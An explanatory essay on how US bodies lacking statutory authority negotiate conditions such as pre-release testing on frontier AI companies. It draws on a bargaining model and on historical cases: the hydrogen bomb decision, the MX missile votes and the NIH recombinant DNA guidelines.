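# How government bodies without legal authority put conditions on frontier AI development

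## What a body without legal authority can bargain with

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, and no US federal body has a general power to license them or stop their release. Officials still want the companies to allow time for testing before a model's public release, accept outside audits and slow their rollouts. On 3 December 2026, members of a White House task force met six companies, which agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies were acting under a voluntary accord, so the officials had to get that deadline by agreement.

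Committees and officials tried bargains of this sort on weapons programmes and biological research decades before they were tried on AI. The same four terms describe all these cases. The *programme* is the fast technical effort that officials want to slow, shape or examine, whether a state or a company runs it. A *policy review* is an organised examination, across the responsible agencies, of whether the programme should continue and on what terms. *Linkage* means making support for the programme depend on such a review or on agreed safeguards. A *lever* is anything a body can give or withhold that the people running the programme need or want.

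### Bodies that cannot give orders

Statutory authority is power that a legislature gives a named body by law, such as the power to forbid, license or fine. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) cites the US Supreme Court's description of agencies as "creatures of statute", which have only the powers Congress has given them. Adler points out in *The Delegation Doctrine* that this holds above all when an agency wants to write rules that bind private conduct.

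Advisory committees have the least to bargain with. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, now part of the U.S. Code (2024), limits them to giving advice unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, and the president or a federal officer makes the decision. A federal officer must chair or attend every meeting and may adjourn it. A committee that the president or an agency set up lapses after two years unless its creator renews it. Committees that advise the president have one small advantage, which is that the president or his delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year of receiving a public report from them.

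White House offices are much closer to political power but have little more legal authority. President Trump announced his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon under secretary and the head of the federal personnel office. Each has legal powers in his own job, but a presidential announcement cannot give the task force statutory authority.

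The remaining agencies have legal powers that cover something else. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, issues binding directives on the security of civilian federal computer systems, but this does not give it power over AI developers. An official may still gain influence over a programme through *borrowed authority*, which means using a power granted for another purpose or held by another agency. The Congressional Research Service explains that when Congress has given a function to one agency, the president cannot transfer it to another without an act of Congress. A White House office that wants to use another agency's licensing power therefore has to work through the official who issues the licence. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI (founded as the US AI Safety Institute, later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and renamed CAISSI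 in 2026), tests companies' models by agreement.

Officials can also simply ask a private party to do what the law does not require, as they did with OpenAI over its GPT-5.6 model in the summer of 2026. Informal government pressure of this kind is called *jawboning*.

### What an executive order can require of a firm

An executive order is a written directive from the president that can tell federal agencies what to do. Its reach over private firms is narrower, because an order has legal effect only if the president's power to issue it comes from an act of Congress or the Constitution (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*).

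Congress has sometimes supplied that power. The Defense Production Act authorises the president to allocate materials, services and facilities, and to require firms to give priority to national defence contracts. President Trump used the Act in April 2020 to direct the Secretary of Agriculture to keep meat and poultry processors running. No statute authorised President Truman in 1952 when he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills ahead of a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional.

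Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in that case, *Youngstown*, is still the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". A president who goes against the will of Congress can rely only on his own constitutional powers. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had already provided other ways to seize property and Truman had not used them. Without a statute authorising it, an order that made AI companies wait for a federal licence would probably be in the zone of twilight at best.

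President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), consists almost entirely of instructions to officials. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies then design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This is a form of *pre-release review*, in which the government tests a model before the public can use it. The president added that nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

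A later president can revoke an executive order, so a company cannot count on a bargain made under one to last. Trump's order, like many others, also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that hands over its model and gets little in return has no claim under the order, though it may have one under a separate contract.

### Approval, funding and cooperation

Most of what such a body can offer or hold back falls under one of three basic levers.

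| Lever | Against a state programme | Against a private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A leader who wants political cover needs the committee's recommendation before he signs. | The firm needs no signature to release a model, but a good test result helps it sell, and another agency may control a permit it does need. |
| Funding | The programme stops when the legislature or the ministry stops paying. | The firm loses a grant or a contract and keeps its other customers. |
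| Cooperation | Other departments can lend staff, data and test sites, or keep them. | Government testers can share classified knowledge and help to find early users, or leave the firm to manage alone. |

Funding shows the gap between the two columns best. Withdrawing it can end a state programme, while a company with tens of billions of dollars in private revenue may hardly notice a lost grant. The law also limits how officials can use public money. Richards discusses a case in which President Trump had ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their help with immigration enforcement. The appeals court applied Jackson's test and ruled that he could not withhold the money without authorisation from Congress. Agencies are also limited in what they can offer, because they may spend only what Congress has appropriated. In Executive Order 14409, Trump therefore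 told the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants who develop AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities.

Government cooperation may be worth more to an AI company than a grant. The same order provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and officials may share the results with developers. A company cannot build such a process itself, however much it spends, because it lacks the secret information the process relies on.

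### What the programme may do in the meantime

A body that obtains a review must still settle when it takes place. A *prior review* must end before the programme, or its next stage, may begin. During the review, the programme can finish its current stage, and a company waiting to release one model may keep training the next.

A *parallel review* runs while the programme continues. President Truman chose this in January 1950, when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue and a review of national policy to start at the same time. The programme loses no time, but the reviewers report to people who have already spent the money and hired the staff, so their findings mostly affect the next decision.

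Staged release is a middle course in which some users get the product while others wait. Under the framework in Executive Order 14409, the government gets access first, followed by trusted partners whom the developer and the government select together, and then by wider release. The company can learn from its first users and perhaps earn something from them. This would amount to a prior review if somebody could stop the next stage, but nobody can under the order. The government's access is limited to a maximum of 30 days, and the developer may go ahead whatever the testers have found.

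Some of these choices burden the programme far more than others, and this largely determines which ones a weak body can get.

### When a firm accepts

A simple rule puts the pieces together. A firm accepts a condition when

C ≤ B + pL

Here C is the firm's cost of accepting, including any advantage lost to rivals, and B is the value of what the body grants in return. The chance that refusal leads to a binding measure or a penalty is p, and L is the added cost to the firm if it does.

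Suppose officials ask a company to hold back a model for 30 days so that they can test it. The numbers here are invented. The delay costs the company $50 million in sales, and staff time and secure access cost another $10 million, so C is 60. The test results and an introduction to government customers are worth $20 million, so B is 20. A licensing law would cost the company $100 million, and the company's lawyers estimate a 50 percent chance that refusing would lead to one. The right-hand side is then 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70. Since 60 is less than 70, the company accepts.

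If p falls from 50 to 25 percent and nothing else changes, the right-hand side falls to 20 + 25 = 45, and the company refuses. The threshold is p = (C − B) / L, which is 40 percent here.

The officials could save the deal by asking for less. If the cost of delay grows evenly by the day, a 21-day wait costs $35 million, which lowers C to 45, and the company is again just willing to agree. The officials lose nine days of testing because the threat was halved. A parallel review, with no delay at all, would lower C to 10, and the company would accept that even without a threat.

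Here, p is how much the firm's own refusal *raises* the chance of a binding measure. If the firm thinks Congress will pass the law whatever the firm does, the threat of that law gives it no reason to accept, however harsh the law may be. The firm might still accept in the hope of a milder law, but p doesn't measure that incentive. The threat can also come from an agency with borrowed authority or from prosecutors.

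The rule is a simpler version of models that economists built for pollution control. The best-known source is Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they study a regulator and a polluter who bargain when legislation is possible but not certain. They find that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. The firm generally cleans up more under the agreement when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, cleanup can reach the socially best level, though this is not guaranteed.

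If the parties can adjust the terms, a weaker threat leads to a less demanding agreement, like the 21 days, whereas with fixed terms it would lead the firm to refuse. A body with hardly any leverage may therefore still get a signed document, and the signature alone is little evidence of how much the firm gave up. The "always" holds only if the condition can be reduced far enough. In the example, staff and secure access cost $10 million however short the test is, so there would be no deal with B at zero and p below 10 percent.

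Suppose $45 million of the company's lost sales would go to competitors. If every competitor waits the same 30 days, the company keeps those sales, C drops to 15, and it accepts without any threat. This gives officials a good reason to negotiate with all the large firms together. But a competitor that stays out can take customers from those that wait. Segerson and Miceli find that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that will face an emissions tax if it misses a joint target, and find that a sub-group of firms still has reason to take part. It is doubtful how far this finding applies to AI, because a firm that stays out may take the others' market as well as avoid the expense of taking part.

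Firms can also try to lower p, the chance that the legislature passes the threatened law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) treats both the content of that law and its chance of passing as outcomes of the model, not fixed inputs. In the example, accepting leaves the company $40 million worse off (60 minus 20), while refusing would cost it $25 million on average if lobbying halved p. The company would therefore come out ahead by refusing if the lobbying cost less than $15 million.

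Officials sometimes lower p without getting anything in return. On 29 September 2026, the day that company leaders signed the voluntary accord, President Trump promised that he would never "stifle" the technology, according to AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He also said that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", so he had not ruled out every penalty. Still, a company that believed his promise had less to fear from refusing. By the rule, its signature suggests that the condition was easy to meet, that the company got something valuable in return, or that the threat came from somewhere other than the president.

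Agreeing and complying are also separate decisions. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Signing one may take little more than a press release. The main burden comes later, when the company has to comply, and the company will weigh that burden against the chance that someone notices a breach and the harm that would follow.

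### When the body's threat is believable

The argument so far assumes the firm believes that the body will withhold what it offered if the firm refuses the condition. But after a refusal, the body could instead give way and let the programme have it without the condition. The threat to withhold is credible only if the body would be worse off giving way. If the firm can see that the body would be better off giving way, it will refuse and wait.

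An agency can usefully offer to help test a developer's models, but threatening to withhold that help gives it little leverage, because an agency that exists to find out what new models can do hurts itself when it refuses to test one. The federal government has a similar problem with access. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told officials to help get covered frontier models, where appropriate, to agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for their cyber defence. If officials shut out a developer, they would also cut those users off from its model.

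A purchasing department's threat to withhold a contract is more credible if a second company sells something nearly as good. If there is only one supplier, withholding the contract mostly hurts the department's own staff, who would go without the product. An advisory committee can withhold a recommendation without spending money, but the president may then stop asking for its advice.

Repeated dealings can make a threat credible even when carrying it out would harm the body making it. If the body gives way once, every other firm will assign a lower p to the body's next warning, and the body has to count that future loss against giving way. A task force that expects to meet the same six companies every few months therefore has more reason to follow through than a committee about to dissolve. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that threats raise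 issues that do not arise when a government pays firms to act. The rule adds B and pL together, but a firm can check that a grant has arrived, whereas it has to guess whether anybody will carry out a threat.

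## The hydrogen bomb and the MX missile, 1949 to 1983

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Some American scientists and officials wanted to answer with a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission would be responsible for building it. Congress had created this body of five civilians in 1946 to run the country's nuclear work, and David Lilienthal was its chairman.

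The Commission took advice from a panel of scientists, the General Advisory Committee. Most advisory committees exist because an official wants them, but the Atomic Energy Act created this one. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) quotes the clause, under which the president appointed nine civilians to advise the Commission on "scientific and technical matters". The Commission could not abolish the committee, but it could ignore the advice. Opponents could also argue from the clause's wording that the committee had exceeded its role, because its best-known objections to the hydrogen bomb were moral and political.

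### What the General Advisory Committee recommended

Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) explained that a hydrogen bomb, or Super, would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily, would almost certainly be needed to start the reaction. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make the explosion bigger, limited only by what a plane or ship could carry.

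The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They also warned that only a test would show whether a design worked. So it would be hard to find out whether the bomb was possible without building one.

No member supported a high-priority programme for the Super, but the committee in effect offered the military a substitute. It wanted the Commission to study new plants for fissionable material, put more effort into atomic weapons for battlefield use and start a project to produce neutrons, which could be used to make several kinds of bomb material.

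The members disagreed about how firm the refusal should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce a Super, which "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate adequately with its existing atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately that the decision on the Super could not be separated from broad national policy. They wanted the president to call the weapon wrong in principle and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because American instruments would probably detect another country's test.

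The committee's formal power lay in giving or withholding approval, but its members also had some influence over whether other physicists cooperated, since those physicists paid attention to what they did. In a memorandum that Lilienthal sent to Truman in 1949, the commissioners doubted that scientists would support an all-out programme unless their leaders backed the policy (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*). They were partly right. In February 1950 Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the Super, told visiting officials that the hesitation of senior scientists was putting off other recruits, but Los Alamos carried on with the people it could get.

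The commissioners split three to two. They normally decided on new weapons after consulting the Defense Department, but they left this decision to the president. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control, and to go ahead with the Super if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Smyth argued that Truman could reverse a decision not to build more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

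### How the compromise lost its condition

On 18 November Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. The committee's members were Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. They could only make recommendations, but they led the three agencies the programme depended on.

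American defence had come to rely on weapons of mass destruction, and Lilienthal wanted officials to review that reliance before they added to it. Johnson regarded the Super as a technical matter that did not need to wait for a policy debate. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, describes a one-sided exchange between the staffs, in which the military had full access to the Commission's technical information and gave it almost no military estimates in return.

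Paul Fine, an analyst at the Commission, estimated that making enough tritium for tests by 1952 might require $150 million worth of new reactors. He also calculated that unless the Supers were very large, they would destroy hardly more area than the fission bombs the Commission could make with the same materials and plants. In December, John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, asked whether a country that had decided to develop the bomb could still decide not to build it in quantity.

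Meanwhile, supporters of the Super were going directly to the president. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word letter in its favour. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued in a memorandum, which the State Department later published, that the bomb's military advantages "decisively outweigh" moral objections. In a second paper, in January, they said they saw no need for a crash programme, but they wanted to know at once whether the bomb was feasible and to start some planning for production. Lilienthal tried to get this paper to Oppenheimer's committee so that it could reply, but Truman considered it confidential advice, so the scientists did not see it.

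Gordon Arneson of the State Department then drafted a compromise. The Commission would find out whether a Super could work while the State and Defense Departments studied national policy. The draft linked production to the policy study by having Truman put off any decision to produce more bombs than the test required until the study was complete.

The special committee dropped it at its meeting on the morning of 31 January 1950, after Johnson asked for its removal and Acheson agreed. Lilienthal obtained two small changes to the public announcement and then made a statement against going ahead. By then he thought it mattered more whether the country first examined its reliance on such weapons than whether it built this one. Acheson found little to disagree with but said that pressure from Congress made delay impossible. His draft also left the Commission's chairman out of the group that would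 do the review, partly because the law required the Commission to keep McMahon's committee informed.

Lilienthal nevertheless joined the recommendation. He had got a review, though not with the timing he wanted, and he could still put his objections to Truman in person. He was also due to leave office on 15 February, so he would have no later negotiations in which a reputation for refusing could help him. In his journals, published in 1964, he compared his dissent that day to saying no to a steamroller.

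The three men saw Truman for about ten minutes. When Lilienthal began to explain his objections, Truman interrupted. He said a quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Edwin Johnson had not mentioned the Super on television in November, and that he now had no choice.

In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman directed the Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). The Commission and the Defense Department would jointly set the scale and pace of the work. In a companion directive, Truman told the Secretaries of State and Defense to re-examine national objectives "in peace and war" and their effect on strategic plans.

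The review was a smaller concession than it looked, because Lilienthal would probably have seen some sort of policy review even if he had refused to sign. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, the National Security Council had already ordered a report on American objectives, commitments and risks on 5 January.

### The production order and NSC-68

The review that followed Truman's directive is known by its file number, NSC-68. The hydrogen bomb programme advanced while the review was under way.

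| Date in 1950 | Event | Days after the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Truman orders the feasibility work and the policy review | 0 |
| 10 March | Truman orders preparations for quantity production | 38 |
| 7 April | The State and Defense Departments deliver NSC-68 | 66 |
| 30 September | Truman approves the conclusions of NSC-68 | 242 |

The production order came four weeks before the review was ready. The discovery that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, had spied for the Soviet Union sped up the decision. The commissioners learned of his spying on 2 February. Military analysts concluded that the Soviet Union might be closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had thought, and on 24 February Johnson proposed an all-out programme. Truman called on the special committee again, this time with Smyth speaking for the Commission. On 10 March Truman accepted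 the committee's advice to prepare for large-scale production of thermonuclear materials, above all tritium.

Johnson had removed the clause that would have made Truman wait, so Truman was not breaking a promise. There was also a reasonable case for starting early, since reactors take years to build and, if the tests failed, the new ones could make material for ordinary atomic bombs. Still, the order began to commit people and money before the reviewers had reported. On 6 April, the day before their report, General Electric agreed to move about half the staff of its Knolls nuclear laboratory to jobs at Hanford, the plutonium site that was going to make the first tritium. If the reviewers had opposed production, they would have had to persuade Truman to undo arrangements like this.

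Keeping the linkage clause would probably have delayed the hydrogen bomb very little. The special committee told Truman in March that nothing could bring the essential tests forward. Smyth had already told Congress that three months of debate had not seriously delayed the work at Los Alamos. The design that the laboratory was pursuing in 1950 turned out not to work, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better approach only in early 1951. The clause failed because nobody in the room would make Johnson face consequences for striking it out.

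The National Security Council's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), known as *NSC 68*, is dated 7 April inside and 14 April on its title page. The group needed 66 days, a little over half the length of the 120-day AI review planned in 2026. Paul Nitze, the new head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the group and was the paper's main author. He had an interest in the arrangement he was reviewing, because in December 1949 he had suggested to Acheson that the government test the weapon's feasibility and re-examine its policy at the same time.

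In January the special committee had raised much the same problem as Manley. The National Security Council paper quotes the committee as asking whether a decision to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" that would follow a successful test. Nitze's group compared four national policies: carrying on as before, withdrawing from commitments abroad, starting a preventive war, and rapidly strengthening the United States and its allies. It chose the last, calling for larger conventional forces, more atomic weapons and more help for allies. It also warned of the dangers if the Soviet Union got a thermonuclear weapon first, and advised against promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

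The paper did not estimate the cost, and Truman asked for an estimate before committing himself. North Korea invaded South Korea in June, and he approved the paper's conclusions in September. Acheson later said the aim had been to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. Lilienthal got a small part of what he had hoped for. Nitze's group proposed more conventional forces as well as more atomic weapons, and it wanted the conventional forces partly so that the country would depend less on atomic weapons.

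The special committee continued after the review ended, and the Defense Department later used it to advance the programme. In a memorandum in the State Department's files, the department cited recent thermonuclear progress and asked the committee to take up the matter as soon as possible. The department said that about 100 deliverable weapons would be of the greatest military significance.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

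By 1952 the United States was preparing to set off its first full-scale thermonuclear device, code-named Mike, on an atoll in the Pacific. That April Acheson appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. Bush urged Acheson to postpone the test.

Bush had two reasons for wanting the test postponed. It was set for 1 November, three days before a presidential election, so the next president would inherit the result without having had any say in it. He also thought a test would end the chance of the one agreement he considered possible with the Soviet Union, a promise by both sides not to test thermonuclear weapons. The idea was close to the pledge Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949. Neither side could be confident in a hydrogen bomb it had never tested, and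 each could detect the other's tests from a distance, so neither would need to let inspectors in. The panel set out the case for postponement in a paper that September, adding that debris from the explosion might help Soviet scientists work out the design.

One serious objection was that Soviet scientists could keep working under such an agreement until they were ready to test, then break it and catch the United States unprepared. The panel answered that the United States already had a large stockpile of atomic bombs, so such a surprise would not leave it defenceless. The panel was asking for a delay of months while the new president decided whether to seek an agreement.

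Acheson took the matter to the special committee in October 1952. Robert Lovett, by then the Secretary of Defense, told the others to put the idea out of their minds and destroy any papers about it. Truman would have welcomed a technical reason to postpone the test by a few days, until after the election, but he would not order a delay. The Mike test took place on schedule and yielded about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Two years later, Bush testified that going ahead without first attempting an agreement had been a grave error.

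The panel had less bargaining power than Lilienthal had in 1950. Lilienthal sat on the committee that made the recommendation, and he led the Commission that had to do the work. The panel had only Acheson's attention, and the programme could go ahead without the panel's approval.

### Whether an earlier review could have changed the outcome

Historians disagree about what a prior review in 1950 would have achieved. Hewlett and Duncan think that by the last week of January the special committee could only justify "the only decision possible under the circumstances". McGeorge Bundy, secretary of the 1952 panel and later national security adviser, argued in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that nobody had given Truman a serious study of the Fermi and Rabi proposal, and that the government missed a chance by not trying it.

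The physicist Herbert York reached a similar view through a different argument. In *The Advisors* (1976) he asked what would have happened if the United States had held off on the hydrogen bomb until the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon. He concluded that the United States could have caught up quickly and relied on its large fission bombs in the meantime. If York is right, a prior review would have been safe even if Soviet work had continued.

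Barton Bernstein doubted that Truman would ever have chosen restraint. In *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), an article about the 1952 proposal, he pointed to the administration's deep distrust of the Soviet Union and the political risk of appearing weak. Acheson's memoirs support this view, since he recalled that he could not dismiss two facts: an American delay would not slow Soviet research, and the public would not tolerate one while diplomats looked for a settlement.

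The Soviet evidence also counts against Bundy. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) showed that Soviet physicists were working on a thermonuclear design before Truman announced his decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of those physicists, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. This makes a lasting agreement look unlikely, but it does not refute York's argument, which does not depend on Soviet cooperation.

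The disagreement is sharpest over a broad review that might have led the United States to give up the bomb. Much less was at stake in Arneson's clause. If Johnson had left it in, Truman would have had to wait for NSC-68 before deciding on production, and that paper favoured a large military build-up. He would very probably have given the same order a few weeks or months later. Changing the reviewers might have mattered more than delaying the decision. George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor on the Policy Planning Staff, had written a long paper that January urging another attempt at international control and a move away from first use of nuclear weapons, but Acheson did not ask him to lead the review.

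### Votes for the MX missile

In 1950 the members of Congress who cared most about the hydrogen bomb wanted it built faster, so nobody used the budget to slow it down. The MX missile is an example of what can happen when the people setting conditions control the money.

The MX was a land-based missile carrying ten warheads that could each strike a different target. Presidents Carter and Reagan both wanted it, but neither found a convincing way to protect it from a Soviet first strike. In December 1982 the House of Representatives voted to remove $988 million for the first five missiles. Congress then froze further development money until both chambers approved a plan for basing the missile.

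Reagan appointed a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. In April 1983 it proposed putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos and developing a small, single-warhead missile that was meant to be a less tempting target. An attacker could eliminate ten warheads by destroying one MX in its silo, but would probably use at least as many warheads as it eliminated when attacking single-warhead missiles. The commission also wanted arms control to focus more on warheads, since limits on the number of missiles encouraged each side to load more warheads onto each one.

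Reagan still needed votes from members of Congress who were unenthusiastic about the MX. In the House, Les Aspin, Al Gore and Norman Dicks led a group of Democrats who wanted the small missile and a more flexible American position in the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. In the Senate, Sam Nunn, William Cohen and Charles Percy asked for a "build-down", under which each side would retire more than one old warhead for every new one it deployed. Reagan promised in letters that May to develop the small missile, revise his negotiating position in line with the commission's report and consider the build-down. Both chambers then released the frozen money.

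| Date | Chamber | For the MX | Against | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1982 | House | 176 | 245 | $988 million for the first five missiles |
| 24 May 1983 | House | 239 | 186 | $625 million for basing work and flight tests |
| 25 May 1983 | Senate | 59 | 39 | The same $625 million |
| 20 July 1983 | House | 220 | 207 | Permission to begin production |
| 1 November 1983 | House | 217 | 208 | About $2.1 billion for 21 missiles |

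The members got most of what Reagan had promised. In June he relaxed a proposed ceiling of 850 missiles on each side that would have made it hard to replace large missiles with small ones. In October he added a form of build-down to the American proposals and sent James Woolsey, a member of the Scowcroft Commission, to join the negotiating team. The Soviet Union did not accept the revised American proposals. By the time its negotiators ended the round in December, without agreeing on a date for the next, Reagan had the money for the first 21 MX missiles.

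Control of the money gave Aspin's group two advantages that Lilienthal had lacked. First, the MX programme would stop if Congress did nothing, so in 1983 Reagan had to persuade Congress to let it go ahead. In 1950 Lilienthal had to persuade Truman to hold back a programme that would otherwise continue. Second, the group's threat to withhold the money was credible, since many of its members would have been content without the MX.

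The other advantage was that the money came in instalments. Reagan had to return to Congress within months, and members could check what he had done about arms control before they voted again. His margin in the House fell from 53 votes in May to 13 in July and 9 in November, when five members could have reversed the result by changing sides. No single member had legal power over the missile, but such close votes gave a handful of them a great deal of leverage.

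Critics of the deal said that Congress was paying for real missiles in return for promises about negotiations. They had a point, because a missile is hard to take back once it is in its silo, while a president can change a negotiating position at any time. Members could punish Reagan for breaking his word only by refusing the next instalment of funding, and they could not make the Soviet Union agree to anything. But they could still stop the programme from growing. In 1985 Congress limited deployment in the existing silos to 50 missiles, half the number that the Scowcroft Commission had recommended, and the Air Force never deployed more. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the small missile in 1992, before any had entered service.

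## Research money as the condition: recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens, 1974 to 2026

Congress could stop the MX missile by refusing to pay for it because nobody else would, but biologists have other sponsors. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, but it has no general power over laboratories that don't take its money. Federal officials have still used research grants to slow experiments that some scientists thought could start an epidemic. They did this with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and with influenza viruses and coronaviruses from 2014. Universities had to accept the conditions, but companies could choose whether to follow them.

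### From a scientists' moratorium to a grant condition

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. Bacteria given this DNA copy it as they multiply and may start to produce something new to them, such as human insulin. In June 1973, scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to raise the risks with the National Academy of Sciences. Their letter to the Academy's president described possible hazards as well as great scientific promise, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*.

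The Academy appointed a panel under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. The panel wanted scientists to postpone certain experiments, NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and experts from around the world to meet and discuss the risks, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982). In a public letter in July 1974, Berg's group asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. *Trust in Science* explains that the group worried nobody could fully predict how the new infectious material would behave.

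The signatories had no power over other researchers, but several had invented the techniques and were giving up their own experiments, which made the request hard to dismiss as an attack on rivals. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with it.

In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. They agreed to build containment into the design of each experiment and to match it to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Physical containment meant special laboratories, and biological containment meant weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them.

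NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, set up in October 1974, turned the Asilomar report into detailed rules, which NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory, from P1, which was close to ordinary practice, to the sealed P4, and prohibited some experiments. Fredrickson lacked the authority to impose the rules on the whole country, but he could make them a condition of NIH grants.

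NIH usually awards a grant to a university, which is responsible for the scientist who does the work. One careless laboratory can endanger other people's funding, so the university has its own reason to supervise research. At first, as Johnson notes, the guidelines covered only research that NIH supported. In December 1978 NIH extended them to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH money for such research. A professor there whose project was funded entirely by a company now had to follow them too. Each institution also needed a biosafety committee to review its projects, which gave NIH local reviewers it could not have employed itself.

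NIH enforced the condition. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his grants the following year. NIH had no comparable penalty for a company without grants.

### The attempt to reach companies

Officials first looked for legal authority in statutes written for other purposes. A committee of federal agencies persuaded its members to apply the guidelines to everyone they funded, but it concluded in March 1977 that no existing law would cover all recombinant DNA work. A law on communicable diseases came close, but officials would have had to argue that recombinant DNA products in general might cause human disease, and they lacked the evidence. The committee recommended a new statute.

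Congress considered many proposals, some to halt recombinant DNA research until the risk was assessed and others to license laboratories. Four congressional committees held extensive hearings in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, cleared committee that year, and a House bill, H.R. 11192, did so in 1978, but neither reached a floor vote.

Scientists had lobbied hard against the bills, and they had new evidence. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn the laboratory bacterium *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic strain by adding foreign DNA. About 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used this strain, according to Johnson. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September. A much milder Senate bill in 1980 would have required companies and other institutions outside the guidelines to notify the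 government of their work, but it also failed. In 1976 thirty House members had asked for a study of the technology. Their request partly led to a broader study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), which Congress received more than two years after the main bills had failed.

NIH then added a voluntary scheme for companies to the guidelines in January 1980. A company could register its own biosafety committee and send projects to NIH for review, just as a university did. Companies feared that competitors would obtain their submissions under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. NIH therefore let companies mark trade secrets, promised to consult them before releasing anything they had marked, and offered to tell them in advance whether it could keep a document confidential. The advisory committee could discuss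 such material in closed session, and it was a crime for a federal employee to leak a trade secret.

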